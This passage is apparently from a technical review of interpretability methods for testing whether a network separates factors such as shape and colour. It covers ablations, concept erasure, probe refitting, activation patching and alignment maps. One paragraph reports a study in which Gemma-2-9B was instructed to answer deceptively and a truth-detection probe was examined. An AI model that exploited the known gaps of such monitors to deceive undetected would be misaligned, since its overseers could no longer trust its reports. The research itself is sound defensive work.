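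Removing a component may change performance only slightly because another part of the model does similar work and can compensate, so a small change does not prove that the removed component does nothing. In *FlowComposer*, training on leaked features improved performance on MIT-States by 0.9 points without the combining module, but by only 0.1 points with it.

*GDLAM* does not report how much these figures vary across seeds. If they vary as much as the scores Chi and colleagues report, the drop of 0.27 is probably real, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.72 is too small to show which of the two losses is better.

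### When the evidence is a set of pictures

*DiLA* makes the strongest claim of these studies. In the full model, the structure path infers an action from the change between two frames and uses it to predict the next structure state. *DiLA* argues that because the action code is small, the network has to leave colour and texture to the content path. The ablated version lacks both the part that infers actions and the part that predicts from them, and its structure path only compresses each frame.

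The researchers compared images from the two models. When they reconstructed frames from the structure path alone, the ablated model's frames contained more visual detail. When they combined the structure of one video with the content of another, texture from the first video appeared in the result. The paper says these results "prove" that the predictive bottleneck is essential for the separation.

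The pictures are good evidence that the ablated model leaks, because texture could hardly appear in the output unless the structure path carried it. They are weaker evidence about the full model, because texture missing from its pictures could still be present in the structure representation in a form the decoder does not use. The paper reports no leakage figure for either model. A new probe for colour or texture, trained on each model's structure representation, would estimate both L₀ and L₁.

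"Essential" is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. Removing the two parts also removes the loss terms that act on them, so the ablation cannot isolate the effect of the bottleneck. It also tests only one alternative, in which nothing replaces the missing parts, and some other mechanism might separate structure from content just as well. The pictures would support the narrower claim that removing the action-learning parts and their losses from this architecture caused visible texture to leak into the structure path.

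### An ablation that points the wrong way

Even with numbers, the same seed and perfectly matched models, an ablation can rank two models in the wrong order. In the small example, shape *a* and colour *b* are each +1 or −1, and block B contains *b* + 0.1*a*. Suppose that this model trained with a separation loss that penalises correlation between blocks. Without the loss, the network learns to put *b* + *a* in block B instead:

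| Shape *a* | Colour *b* | B with the loss | B without the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.1 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −2 |

A researcher trains logistic regression to predict shape from block B in each model. In the model trained with the loss, the probe classifies by the sign of B and scores 50 per cent, as before. In the model trained without the loss, the same rule is right for the objects at +2 and −2. For the two at 0, the probe can only guess and is right half the time, so its accuracy is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 75 per cent.

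The amount of information B contains about shape changes in the other direction. With the loss, the leak is the full 1 bit about shape, because all four values of B are different. Without the loss, B determines the shape for half the objects, but the two objects at 0 have different shapes, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains for them. The average remaining uncertainty is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the leak is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

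The apparent effect of the loss depends on how the researcher measures it:

| Measurement of shape in block B | With the loss | Without the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with shape | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 50% | 75% |
| Best single threshold | 75% | 75% |
| Non-linear probe | 100% | 75% |
| Information | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

The separation loss made the shape signal in block B ten times weaker, and in doing so moved apart the two objects that were at 0. A non-linear probe can now identify every shape, where before it had to guess for half of them. However, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 75 per cent to chance, so someone who used only that probe could wrongly conclude that the loss had removed shape from the block.

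The loss may still be useful. If a reader adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to block B, the best possible accuracy for shape is about 52 per cent with the loss and 74 per cent without it, so the loss nearly eliminates the leak for a reader that imprecise. A paper could defend that claim with the right test, but it should not describe the block as free of shape.

### Varying the strength of the component

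An ordinary ablation compares a model that has the component at full strength with one that lacks it. A dose-response design also tests several strengths in between. For a loss term, this means retraining the model with different weights on the term. Every version has the same architecture and number of parameters, so capacity is not a confound. If each strength has several runs, a steady trend across many strengths is also harder to attribute to a lucky seed than a single difference is.

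In the small example, let block B contain *b* + *ca*, where a stronger separation loss gives a smaller *c*:

| Leak strength *c* | Logistic regression | Leak that its cross-entropy establishes | True leak | Best accuracy with noise of standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.007 bits | 1 bit | 52% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.15 bits | 1 bit | 62% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 74% |

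The accuracy of logistic regression stays at 50 per cent until *c* reaches 1, so a researcher who plotted it would think the leak appeared suddenly there. Cross-entropy, which accounts for the probe's confidence, rises steadily and would reveal a problem much earlier. The true leak is a full bit for every *c* between 0 and 1, then drops to half a bit at exactly 1, where two objects happen to share a value. The last column rises steadily because noise hides weak signals. A smooth curve can therefore show that a leak is weakening for a particular reader, but a noiseless, unlimited reader sees no improvement until *c* is exactly zero.

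Locatello and colleagues tested six penalty strengths, and their results include a real example of conflicting curves. The encoder of a variational autoencoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and training uses random samples drawn around the mean. Most of the penalties discourage dependence between the coordinates of these samples, but researchers who later use the representation usually take the mean.

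Locatello and colleagues estimated the total correlation, a measure of dependence among all the coordinates, for both the sampled and mean versions of the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, total correlation generally fell in the samples but rose in the means. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts directly on the means. Researchers would therefore have judged the penalties effective from the samples alone, but usually harmful from the means alone. The results across six penalty strengths show that this disagreement is systematic, so researchers should measure whichever version of the representation will be used.

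Varying a component's strength provides evidence about separation only if the study tests more than two strengths and measures separation directly. *DiLA* varied the size of its bottleneck, on the reasoning that a smaller one should keep more appearance out of the structure path but reduce visual accuracy somewhat. It compared a version with 8 structure numbers per patch and 128 action numbers to one with 32 and 256. The smaller version did worse on every measure. One of these measures transfers an action to another video and back to test whether the action code is independent of appearance, and its error was 0.446 for the smaller version and 0.360 for the larger.

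This result does not support the idea that a tighter bottleneck always gives a more transferable action code. It does not refute the claim about leakage either, because the study changed both sizes together and poor video generation also lowers scores on the transfer test. To test the proposed mechanism, researchers could vary only the size of the action code and probe the structure path for appearance at each size. Each size would still require a separately trained network, which may arrange its factors differently.

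## Deleting directions and blocks from a trained model

An activation ablation measures the same trained network before and after a deletion, so, unlike in a training ablation, both measurements concern the same learned arrangement of factors. If deleting the shape block worsens only the answers about shape, this network's output heads depend on that block for shape and not for colour. Whether the result shows anything more depends on what the deletion removed.

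### Three ways to delete

Zero ablation sets the chosen numbers to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a reference set of inputs. Projection removes one direction and keeps everything perpendicular to it. If *h* is the representation and *w* is a vector of length 1, the new representation is:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

The dot product h·w measures how far *h* extends along *w*, so subtracting (h·w)*w* from *h* gives a vector h′ with no component along *w*. In the small example, an object with both factors equal to +1 has *h* = (1, 1.1). With *w* = (0, 1), h·w is 1.1 and h′ is (1, 0), the same result as setting block B to zero. Repeating this for each of several perpendicular directions deletes a larger subspace.

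Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, prefer the mean to zero because later parts of a network may rely on a component's usual value as a constant. Suppose a shape block takes the values 4.9 and 5.1, and the colour head adds this number to the colour signal *b*, subtracts 5 and takes the sign. Zeroing the block makes the head compute the sign of *b* − 5, which is always negative, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Replacing the block with its mean of 5 leaves the accuracy at 100 per cent. Zero ablation would therefore suggest that the colour head needs to know the shape, when it only needs the constant. (In the small example both blocks have a mean of zero, so the two methods agree.)

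### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists use double dissociation to show that two functions rely on separate parts of the brain. Damage to one region impairs only the first function, and damage to another impairs only the second. In a factorised network, deleting block A should harm only task *a*, and deleting block B should harm only task *b*. Finding only the first result would be weaker evidence, because task *a* might be more sensitive to any damage.

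The small example passes this test perfectly:

| | Shape head | Colour head | Best new reader of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Block A deleted | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Block B deleted | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Each head receives zero when its own block is deleted, so it can only guess. This is good evidence that the heads use the blocks separately, since each depends only on its own block. But block B contains *b* + 0.1*a*, so the three-cut probe can still recover every shape from it after block A, the shape head's input, is deleted. A double dissociation shows how the existing heads use the blocks, but it cannot establish that each factor is encoded only in its own block.

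A failed dissociation can also mislead if the researcher deletes the wrong parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and examined two that share no computation. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. They looked for separate parts in three ways: by sorting individual neurons into groups, by rotating the representation, and by applying a more general invertible linear map. They then set one part to zero at every time step, mapped the result back and measured accuracy on both tasks.

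Saha and colleagues' index of double dissociation is higher when deleting a part damages its own task, and lower when the deletion also damages the other task. In tanh networks, the index was 0.00 when they assigned neurons to tasks by how strongly each responded, and 0.08 when they searched for a better assignment. It rose to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general linear map. A researcher who deleted only neurons would have missed the separation. However, they trained the maps so that each part held enough information for its own task. As in the small example, a part could pass the deletion test and still carry information about the other task.

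Using the same task to select the parts and to test them can also favour a positive result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by finding the neurons critical for one task and disrupting them during a different one. It then compares the damage when the two tasks belong to the same cognitive domain with the damage when they belong to different domains.

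### Fitting the probe again after the deletion

Researchers often delete a direction that a probe has found instead of a whole block. They take a large fall in task accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and a fall near zero as evidence that it does not. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property from the layer. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this by fitting a new probe after the deletion, on three tasks:

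- Parity: is the number of ones so far in a binary string odd or even?
- S₃: which of six possible orderings of three objects results from the swaps and rotations so far?
- Dyck-2: how deeply nested is the current position in a sequence with two kinds of bracket?

The main experiments used five kinds of network, each with four layers of 128 numbers: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a running state as they read) and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). There were 60 runs in total, with four seeds for each kind of network.

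The new probes recovered almost all of the accuracy. For the transformer on Dyck-2, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion, and for Mamba on Parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 runs, accuracy changed by at most 0.02. The two exceptions were both runs of Mamba on Parity, and only one of them was substantial, so Jiang's statement that accuracy recovers "in every cell" is slightly too strong.

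Jiang explains the result with a representation that stores a two-valued target *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). Suppose the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate gives (0, *y*), so the old probe fails, but a new probe can use the second coordinate. Task accuracy collapses if the rest of the network also uses the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it uses the second. The target is equally available in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network could do the task without that information.

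Jiang concludes that deleting one direction does not test necessity. This is right about whether the information is necessary, but a large drop in accuracy still shows that the network's current weights depend on the deleted direction, provided that deleting comparable random directions does little harm. On Dyck-2, deleting the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by close to a third, while deleting random directions with similar variance lowered it by at most 0.4 per cent. This supports the claim that the network uses the direction, but not that the deletion removed the information, because a refitted probe could still recover it.

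The refit check can miss information, as any probe can. In the small example, a logistic regression refitted after block A is deleted would predict shape no better than chance, so the deletion would look complete.

Jiang also found two ways the procedure itself can produce a small drop. A probe trained on rescaled coordinates may point along a direction in which the original representation hardly varies, so deleting that direction changes almost nothing. This happened with a larger, pretrained Mamba on Parity, where deleting one direction gave a drop of 0.02 per cent but deleting a larger subspace gave a drop of 89 per cent. The choice of layer can matter as much, because when several layers give perfect probe accuracy, the "best" one depends on how the software breaks ties. In the small Mamba on Dyck-2, one such layer gave a drop of 12 to 14 per cent and the next gave none.

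### Deleting directions until the probe fails

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) continues where a single deletion stops:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its direction out of the representation.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance.

Jiang deleted all the directions found this way from the running network, and compared the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size. The comparison is necessary because deleting 100 directions out of 128 may be harmful whatever they contain. The relative drop is (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance), so 1 means that the network fell to chance:

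| Network | Parity: probe accuracy left (chance 0.50) | Parity: relative drop | S₃: probe accuracy left (chance 0.17) | S₃: relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.194 | 0.968 |
| Mamba | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.222 | 0.974 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.184 | 0.981 |
| LSTM | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.561 | 0.925 |
| GRU | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.349 | 0.853 |

In nine of the ten cases the network lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of its relative accuracy. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.039. These networks clearly depend on the deleted subspaces, although according to Jiang's main text single directions had cost them at most 4.9 per cent. (An appendix gives single-direction drops on Parity of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, so the size of this contrast is uncertain.)

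The erasure was often incomplete. Jiang capped it at 100 directions, and in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network, at least some runs reached the cap before the probe fell to chance. For the LSTM on Parity, a new probe still predicted parity correctly 86 per cent of the time after the erasure, but the network had lost nearly all its ability to do the task, so it had relied on the deleted directions. In one run of Mamba on Parity, by contrast, deleting 23 directions brought the probe to 0.514, essentially chance, and the network still solved the task. It may have used information that no linear probe could read.

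On Dyck-2, every erasure reached the size cap, and deleting random subspaces of that size lowered performance by between 0.31 and 0.64. Jiang therefore compares deletions of 32 directions. Deleting the probe's subspace lowered performance by 0.83 in the transformer and by 0.56 and 0.67 in the two state-space models, while deleting random subspaces lowered it by less than 0.04. The LSTM and GRU results are weaker because deleting random subspaces lowered their performance by 0.28 and 0.14.

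Deleting a random subspace of the same size controls for the number of directions deleted, but not for what else the original directions encode. The directions that predict shape might also encode colour. If the part of the network that performs the shape task uses both, deleting those directions would hurt its performance for two reasons. A study of a factorised network should therefore also measure how much the deletion hurts tasks that depend on other factors, and compare this with the effect of deleting random subspaces.

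**Pretrained models.** Jiang repeated the erasure on two fine-tuned language models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, whose layers have 768 numbers. The erasure could remove at most 256 directions, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within that limit. On Parity, the relative drops were 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, against 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. New probes still scored 0.54 and 0.64 after the erasure. Jiang treats these drops as lower bounds on the drop a complete erasure would cause. On Dyck-2, Pythia's relative drop was 0.92, but erasing a random subspace caused a drop of 0.42, so much of the damage may have nothing to do with nesting depth.

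The results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity, so Jiang draws conclusions from the experiments as a whole. All the models are small, and the tasks have exact formal rules, so the figures may not carry over to properties such as colour or tone of voice.

Jiang's sweep across layers also shows that the layer where a property is easiest to read is not always the layer where deleting its direction does most harm. On Dyck-2, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting its direction there lowered performance by only 0.67 per cent, compared with 46 per cent at layer 19. A study that tested only layer 23 would have found almost no dependence on the deleted direction.

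### Linear erasure and what it leaves

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP in 2020 to guard protected attributes. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues used it for amnesic probing, which Davies and Khakzar describe as erasing a property, such as part of speech, inside a language model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Elazar and colleagues found that the properties that are easiest to probe are not necessarily the most important for the task.

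LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the repeated fitting with one formula. It makes the smallest change to the representation, in the least-squares sense, that prevents any linear predictor of the property from doing better than the best constant guess. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) specifies that this guarantee covers every convex loss, including the usual loss for logistic regression.

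In the small example, LEACE removes colour completely but simple projection does not. The formula that decodes colour is B − 0.1A, so a researcher might project out the direction (−0.1, 1), scaled to length 1. But colour enters the representation along (0, 1), which is not quite parallel to this direction. The projection therefore leaves roughly *a* + 0.1*b* in block A, which had no colour before, and a tenth of that in block B. LEACE instead subtracts the decoded colour from block B and leaves block A unchanged. The result is (*a*, 0.1*a*).

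LEACE succeeds here because colour enters the representation linearly. In the product model, which stores *a* and *ab*, neither number correlates with colour, so LEACE changes nothing. Linear probes already can't find colour, which is all LEACE guarantees, but multiplying the two numbers gives the colour. A later layer could multiply them, and a linear probe would then find colour there. This may be why Elazar and colleagues could often recover a property in later layers after erasing it from an earlier one.

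The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that estimation error can leave enough linear dependence in new data for a probe to beat chance. Researchers should therefore fit the eraser on one set of data, train the new probe on a second and test the probe on a third.

Newer methods try to remove non-linear traces. *MANCE* (2026) describes one that repeatedly trains a non-linear probe and moves each representation towards the probe's decision boundary, where the probe can only guess. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection and finds that the property becomes harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions, although other factors may be lost too. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier non-linear methods offer limited guarantees of complete erasure. Jiang cites an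 experiment in which protection against one non-linear probe did not extend to another.

Complete erasure can be the wrong goal when factors depend on each other. In the fruit example, even a block that contains only colour differs on average between banana-shaped fruit and the rest. To make the block independent of shape, an eraser would have to treat yellow bananas differently from yellow lemons, which would add shape information that colour does not imply. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves more generally that if two factors are dependent, a representation that keeps information about the first and is independent of the second must leak information about the second once the first is known. Such a block would fail Almudévar and Ortega's conditional test. *Operational Abstractions* checks for this leak by fitting separate probes within each class of the task.

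### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures for interventions of this kind. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. To measure both, they train validation probes that are not used in the intervention. This selectivity is different from probe selectivity, which is measured with control tasks.

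For erasure of a property with *k* possible values, a validation probe should end up giving every value the same probability. Completeness is:

c = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and an even split. If a probe for singular or plural assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after the erasure, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for another property before and after the erasure, scaled so that 1 means no change. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low. For instance, an erasure that changes nothing is perfectly selective but not complete.

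Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the grammatical number of the nearer noun ("keys"). They trained the validation probes on data in which the two were independent. In the final layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. RLACE, another linear eraser, scored 0.30 and 0.78. Methods that switched the target between singular and plural, instead of deleting it, had far higher completeness.

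The low completeness scores may reflect errors by the validation probes rather than failed erasure, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge. The probes were never trained on erased representations, and no English sentence has a subject without a number. For example, an eraser that sets every representation to the same vector destroys all the information, but a validation probe might classify that vector as "plural" with high confidence, giving a completeness of zero. Completeness can also be too high. In Jiang's two-coordinate example, a validation probe that uses only the deleted first coordinate would predict 50-50, giving a completeness of 1, although *y* remains in the second coordinate.

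A probe fitted to the erased data would avoid both errors. Canby and colleagues object to the related practice of judging an erasure by whether fine-tuning can make the model use the property again. They argue that what matters for an existing model is whether it already uses the property. This is fair for separate use, since the heads are not retrained after a deletion, but a claim of exclusivity still needs newly fitted probes.

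### Ablating only what the probe weights most

Even when deleting a probe's direction changes a network's behaviour, the parts of the representation that most affect the probe's output may have little effect on that behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements using the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions.

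They ranked the features twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two lists had only about 12 per cent of their top features in common. They then deleted sets of equal size and counted how often the answer changed between "True" and "False":

| Deleted features | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13 to 27%, depending on the number of features |
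| High on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model kept giving valid answers throughout, so general damage does not explain the changes. The probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as the shared features (0.24 against 0.05), but changed fewer answers. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features still changed more answers, but the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent against 8.5.

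The comparison favoured the shared features, because the researchers selected them partly for their effect on the answer. This does not fully explain the result, because features chosen for sensitivity alone changed only 5.4 per cent of answers. Counting changed answers misses effects that weaken an answer without reversing it.

Deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the study does not show that the direction is irrelevant. Deleting 16 features chosen by both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they were active changed 17.6 per cent. Ranking by alignment alone, which ignores whether a feature is active, failed. The main experiments cover one model, one layer and one task, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. The practical lesson for a factorised network is to test a block's role by deleting what lies in it during real inputs, instead of inferring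 that role from a probe's weights.

### When later layers compensate

A deletion can also understate a component's importance, because later parts of the network may compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observed this in language models recalling facts (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads across several models and a broad range of text. The compensation was partial and noisy, and its size varied between heads.

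Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. They varied the core's signal with a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at λ = 0 it is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite version. The contribution of a later component *r* to the correct answer followed a straight line:

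E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If γ_r is negative, the component counteracts the core in the intact model, and deleting the core's signal removes that effect. Suppose the core adds 3 to the score for the correct answer, and a later component has own_r = 1 and γ_r = −2. The intact model's score is 3 + (1 − 2) = 2. At λ = 0 the core adds nothing and the later component adds 1, so the score is 1. The deletion lowers the score by only 1, although the core contributed 3.

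Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The relationship was linear only for λ between −1 and 1. They chose the components for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so other components may behave differently.

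Different kinds of ablation can also give different results because they apply different doses. Zero and mean ablation rarely set λ to exactly 0, and the value they set depends on the input. One method may leave part of the signal in place while another reverses it.

In a factorised network, compensation can hide a leak that the network can use. Suppose the shape head in the small example normally uses block A, but applies the three cuts to block B whenever A is zero. Deleting either block alone leaves the head's accuracy at 100 per cent, so a researcher who deleted one block at a time would conclude that the head needs neither. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent only when both blocks are deleted.

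## Swapping and steering parts of a representation

Deleting a block can show that a reader depends on it, but not that the block's value determines the reader's answer. If block A carries shape, replacing a round object's block A with a square object's should change the answer about shape from "round" to "square" without changing the answer about colour. Researchers test such predictions with interchange interventions, also called activation patching.

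### How a swap works

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source and store the value of the chosen part of its representation.
2. Run the network on the base until it reaches the same layer.
3. Replace the chosen part with the stored value and keep the rest of the base's representation.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the output.

If the chosen part is a subspace, the researcher first rotates the representation so that the subspace lines up with a set of coordinates, and rotates it back after the swap.

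*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for language models built around this operation. A model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". The researcher then replaces one feature of the representation with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the answer changes to "Asia", the feature carries the continent. The same swap in a prompt about the language spoken in Paris should still give "French". If the answer changes to "Japanese", the feature also carries the language.

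The benchmark scores these two demands separately and averages them:

Cause = share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value

Iso = share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

The Disentangle score averages Cause and Iso, so a swap can score 0.5 without separating any attributes. Suppose the two cities differ in every attribute. A swap of the whole representation that transfers everything has a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, and a swap that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. The harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues use for erasure would give both swaps 0.

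A perfect score may also be impossible for attributes that depend on each other. A city's country determines its continent, so a perfect feature for country would have to let us make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be fully separable in a given model. A low score can therefore mean either that the model mixes the attributes or that the method picked the wrong part of the representation.

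The best method they evaluated on Llama2-7B learns a subspace by training on both demands at once. They score it on cities or prompt wordings held out from training, so memorised answers cannot explain its success. But training selects the subspace for passing swaps of this kind. In a network whose designer has already fixed which block should carry which factor, a researcher can run the swap without first searching for a subspace, so passing is stronger evidence for the intended factorisation.

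### The leaky model passes for its own heads

In the small example, block A holds the shape *a* and block B holds the colour plus a leak, *b* + 0.1*a*. The table shows swaps between a base with both factors at +1 and a source with both at −1. The last column adds another reader, the three-cut probe that recovers shape from block B:

| | Block A | Block B | Shape head | Colour head | Probe for shape on B |
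|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +1 | +1.1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Source | −1 | −1.1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Base with the source's A | −1 | +1.1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Base with the source's B | +1 | −1.1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

With the network's own heads, both swaps succeed for this and every other pair of objects, and Cause, Iso and Disentangle all equal 1 despite the leak. With the probe on block B, both swaps fail, because its shape prediction stays the same when block A changes and flips when block B changes. Whether a swap succeeds therefore depends on which head or probe reads the representation.

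A third reader is the decoder from the theory section, which computes B − 0.1A before it paints the object. After the swap of block A, this gives 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 instead of 1, so the colour comes out slightly too strong. A researcher would notice the leak by measuring the painted colour, but would miss it by recording only "red" or "blue".

Swaps detect the product model, which stores *a* and *ab* and recovers colour by multiplying them. When the two shapes differ, swapping *a* always flips the colour answer, so Iso for that swap is 0. Leakage probes miss this because they test each block separately, while the swap tests how the colour reader combines them.

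Huang and colleagues prefer swaps because most other interventions set a representation to values that no input produces, but a swap can still combine real values in a way that no input does. In the example, an object with A = −1 has a B of either +0.9 or −1.1, so the swapped state (−1, +1.1) is new, even though each value occurs in some object. In a real network, later layers may respond unpredictably to such a combination.

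### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed in a subspace that the network does not normally use for the factor. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion, in which the swap changes the answer by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

The swap in question replaces only the part of the representation that lies along one direction. If *h* is the base's representation, *h*′ the source's and *v* a direction of length 1, the result is:

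h_new = h + [(h′ − h)·v] v

Suppose a layer has three numbers. One is a copy of the shape that no later layer reads. One is dormant, which means it is 0 for every input but would affect the shape head if it changed. The last is the working copy of the shape. The shape head takes the sign of the working number plus twice the dormant one:

| | Unread copy | Dormant | Working copy | Sum in the shape head |
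|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, shape +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, shape −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap the unread copy | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the dormant number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap along an equal mix of the two | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Swap the working copy | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Swapping the unread copy or the dormant number alone does not change the answer, but a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes it every time. This swap takes the difference in shape from the unread copy and puts half of it into the dormant number, which then overrides the working copy. If the colour head reads none of these numbers, the swap also leaves colour unchanged and gets a perfect Disentangle score. A search for directions that flip the answer could therefore return this one and miss the working copy.

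The problem remains in subspaces with more dimensions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* extends the argument to them and demonstrates it on indirect object identification, a task in which a language model must name the person who receives something.

To check for the illusion, a researcher can remove from *v* the part that later layers ignore and repeat the swap. In the example, the new swap does not change the dormant number, so the effect disappears. Another sign of the illusion is that the original swap sets the dormant number to −1, a value that no real input produces.

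An unread part alone does not discredit a direction. A swap along (1, 0, 1)/√2 replaces both the unread copy and the working copy. It changes the answer by replacing the working copy, so it still works after the researcher removes the unread part. Directions learned from finite data will often contain some component that later layers don't read, so a test that rejected all such directions would also reject good explanations.

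A second reply is that the mixed direction does control the answer, so how it does this may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output. But the illusion undermines the further claim that the network normally carries information about shape along this direction. Whether something counts as "dormant" also depends on the data, since a number that is constant across one set of prompts may vary in another. The best way to check whether it varies is to test a wider range of inputs.

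### When the map does the work

Besides swapping coordinates or straight directions, researchers can transform the representation with a nonlinear function, swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back. The function is called an alignment map when the new coordinates are supposed to match the variables of an algorithm. Researchers then measure how often the network's output after a swap agrees with the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to its variables.

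The product model fails the swap with its original blocks, but it can pass if the researcher first applies a nonlinear map. For the model's four representations, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *xy*) turns (*a*, *ab*) into (*a*, *b*). When the researcher swaps the first number and converts back, the colour answer no longer changes. Both results are correct, but only the failure concerns the factorisation that the designer built.

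*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two logical circuits for the same task. The first checks whether the items in each of two pairs match, then checks whether the two results agree. The second computes the first pair's result and the final answer directly, with no separate variable for the second pair. A reversible translation turns one circuit into the other, because the first pair's result and the final answer together determine the second pair's result. A flexible enough map can therefore make a network that skips an intermediate step look like one that takes it.

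In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result. If the map may be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. Two of these conditions allow the map to do the whole computation itself. Different inputs must have different internal states, so the input can be recovered from the state. Every possible output must also be reachable from some state, so the map can convert back to a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

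Their experiments show that this is a practical problem. Alignment maps reached 100 per cent agreement on indirect object identification in language models with random weights. They exceeded 80 per cent in smaller random networks on a task that compares pairs of items. A researcher who uses a flexible map should therefore fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang train probes on random labels. If the map succeeds on both the trained and untrained networks, its success is not evidence of what training produced.

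Sutter and colleagues point out that restricting the map to linear functions avoids this triviality. A linear map can rotate and stretch a representation, but it cannot look up the right answer for each input. Geiger and colleagues give a philosophical reason for such restrictions, which is that looser rules for mapping a system onto a computation may allow too many claims about what the system represents. They argue that the most useful way to decide which maps to allow is to consider generalisation and prediction. On that view, a map is justified if it predicts the effects of interventions that the researcher did not use to fit it.

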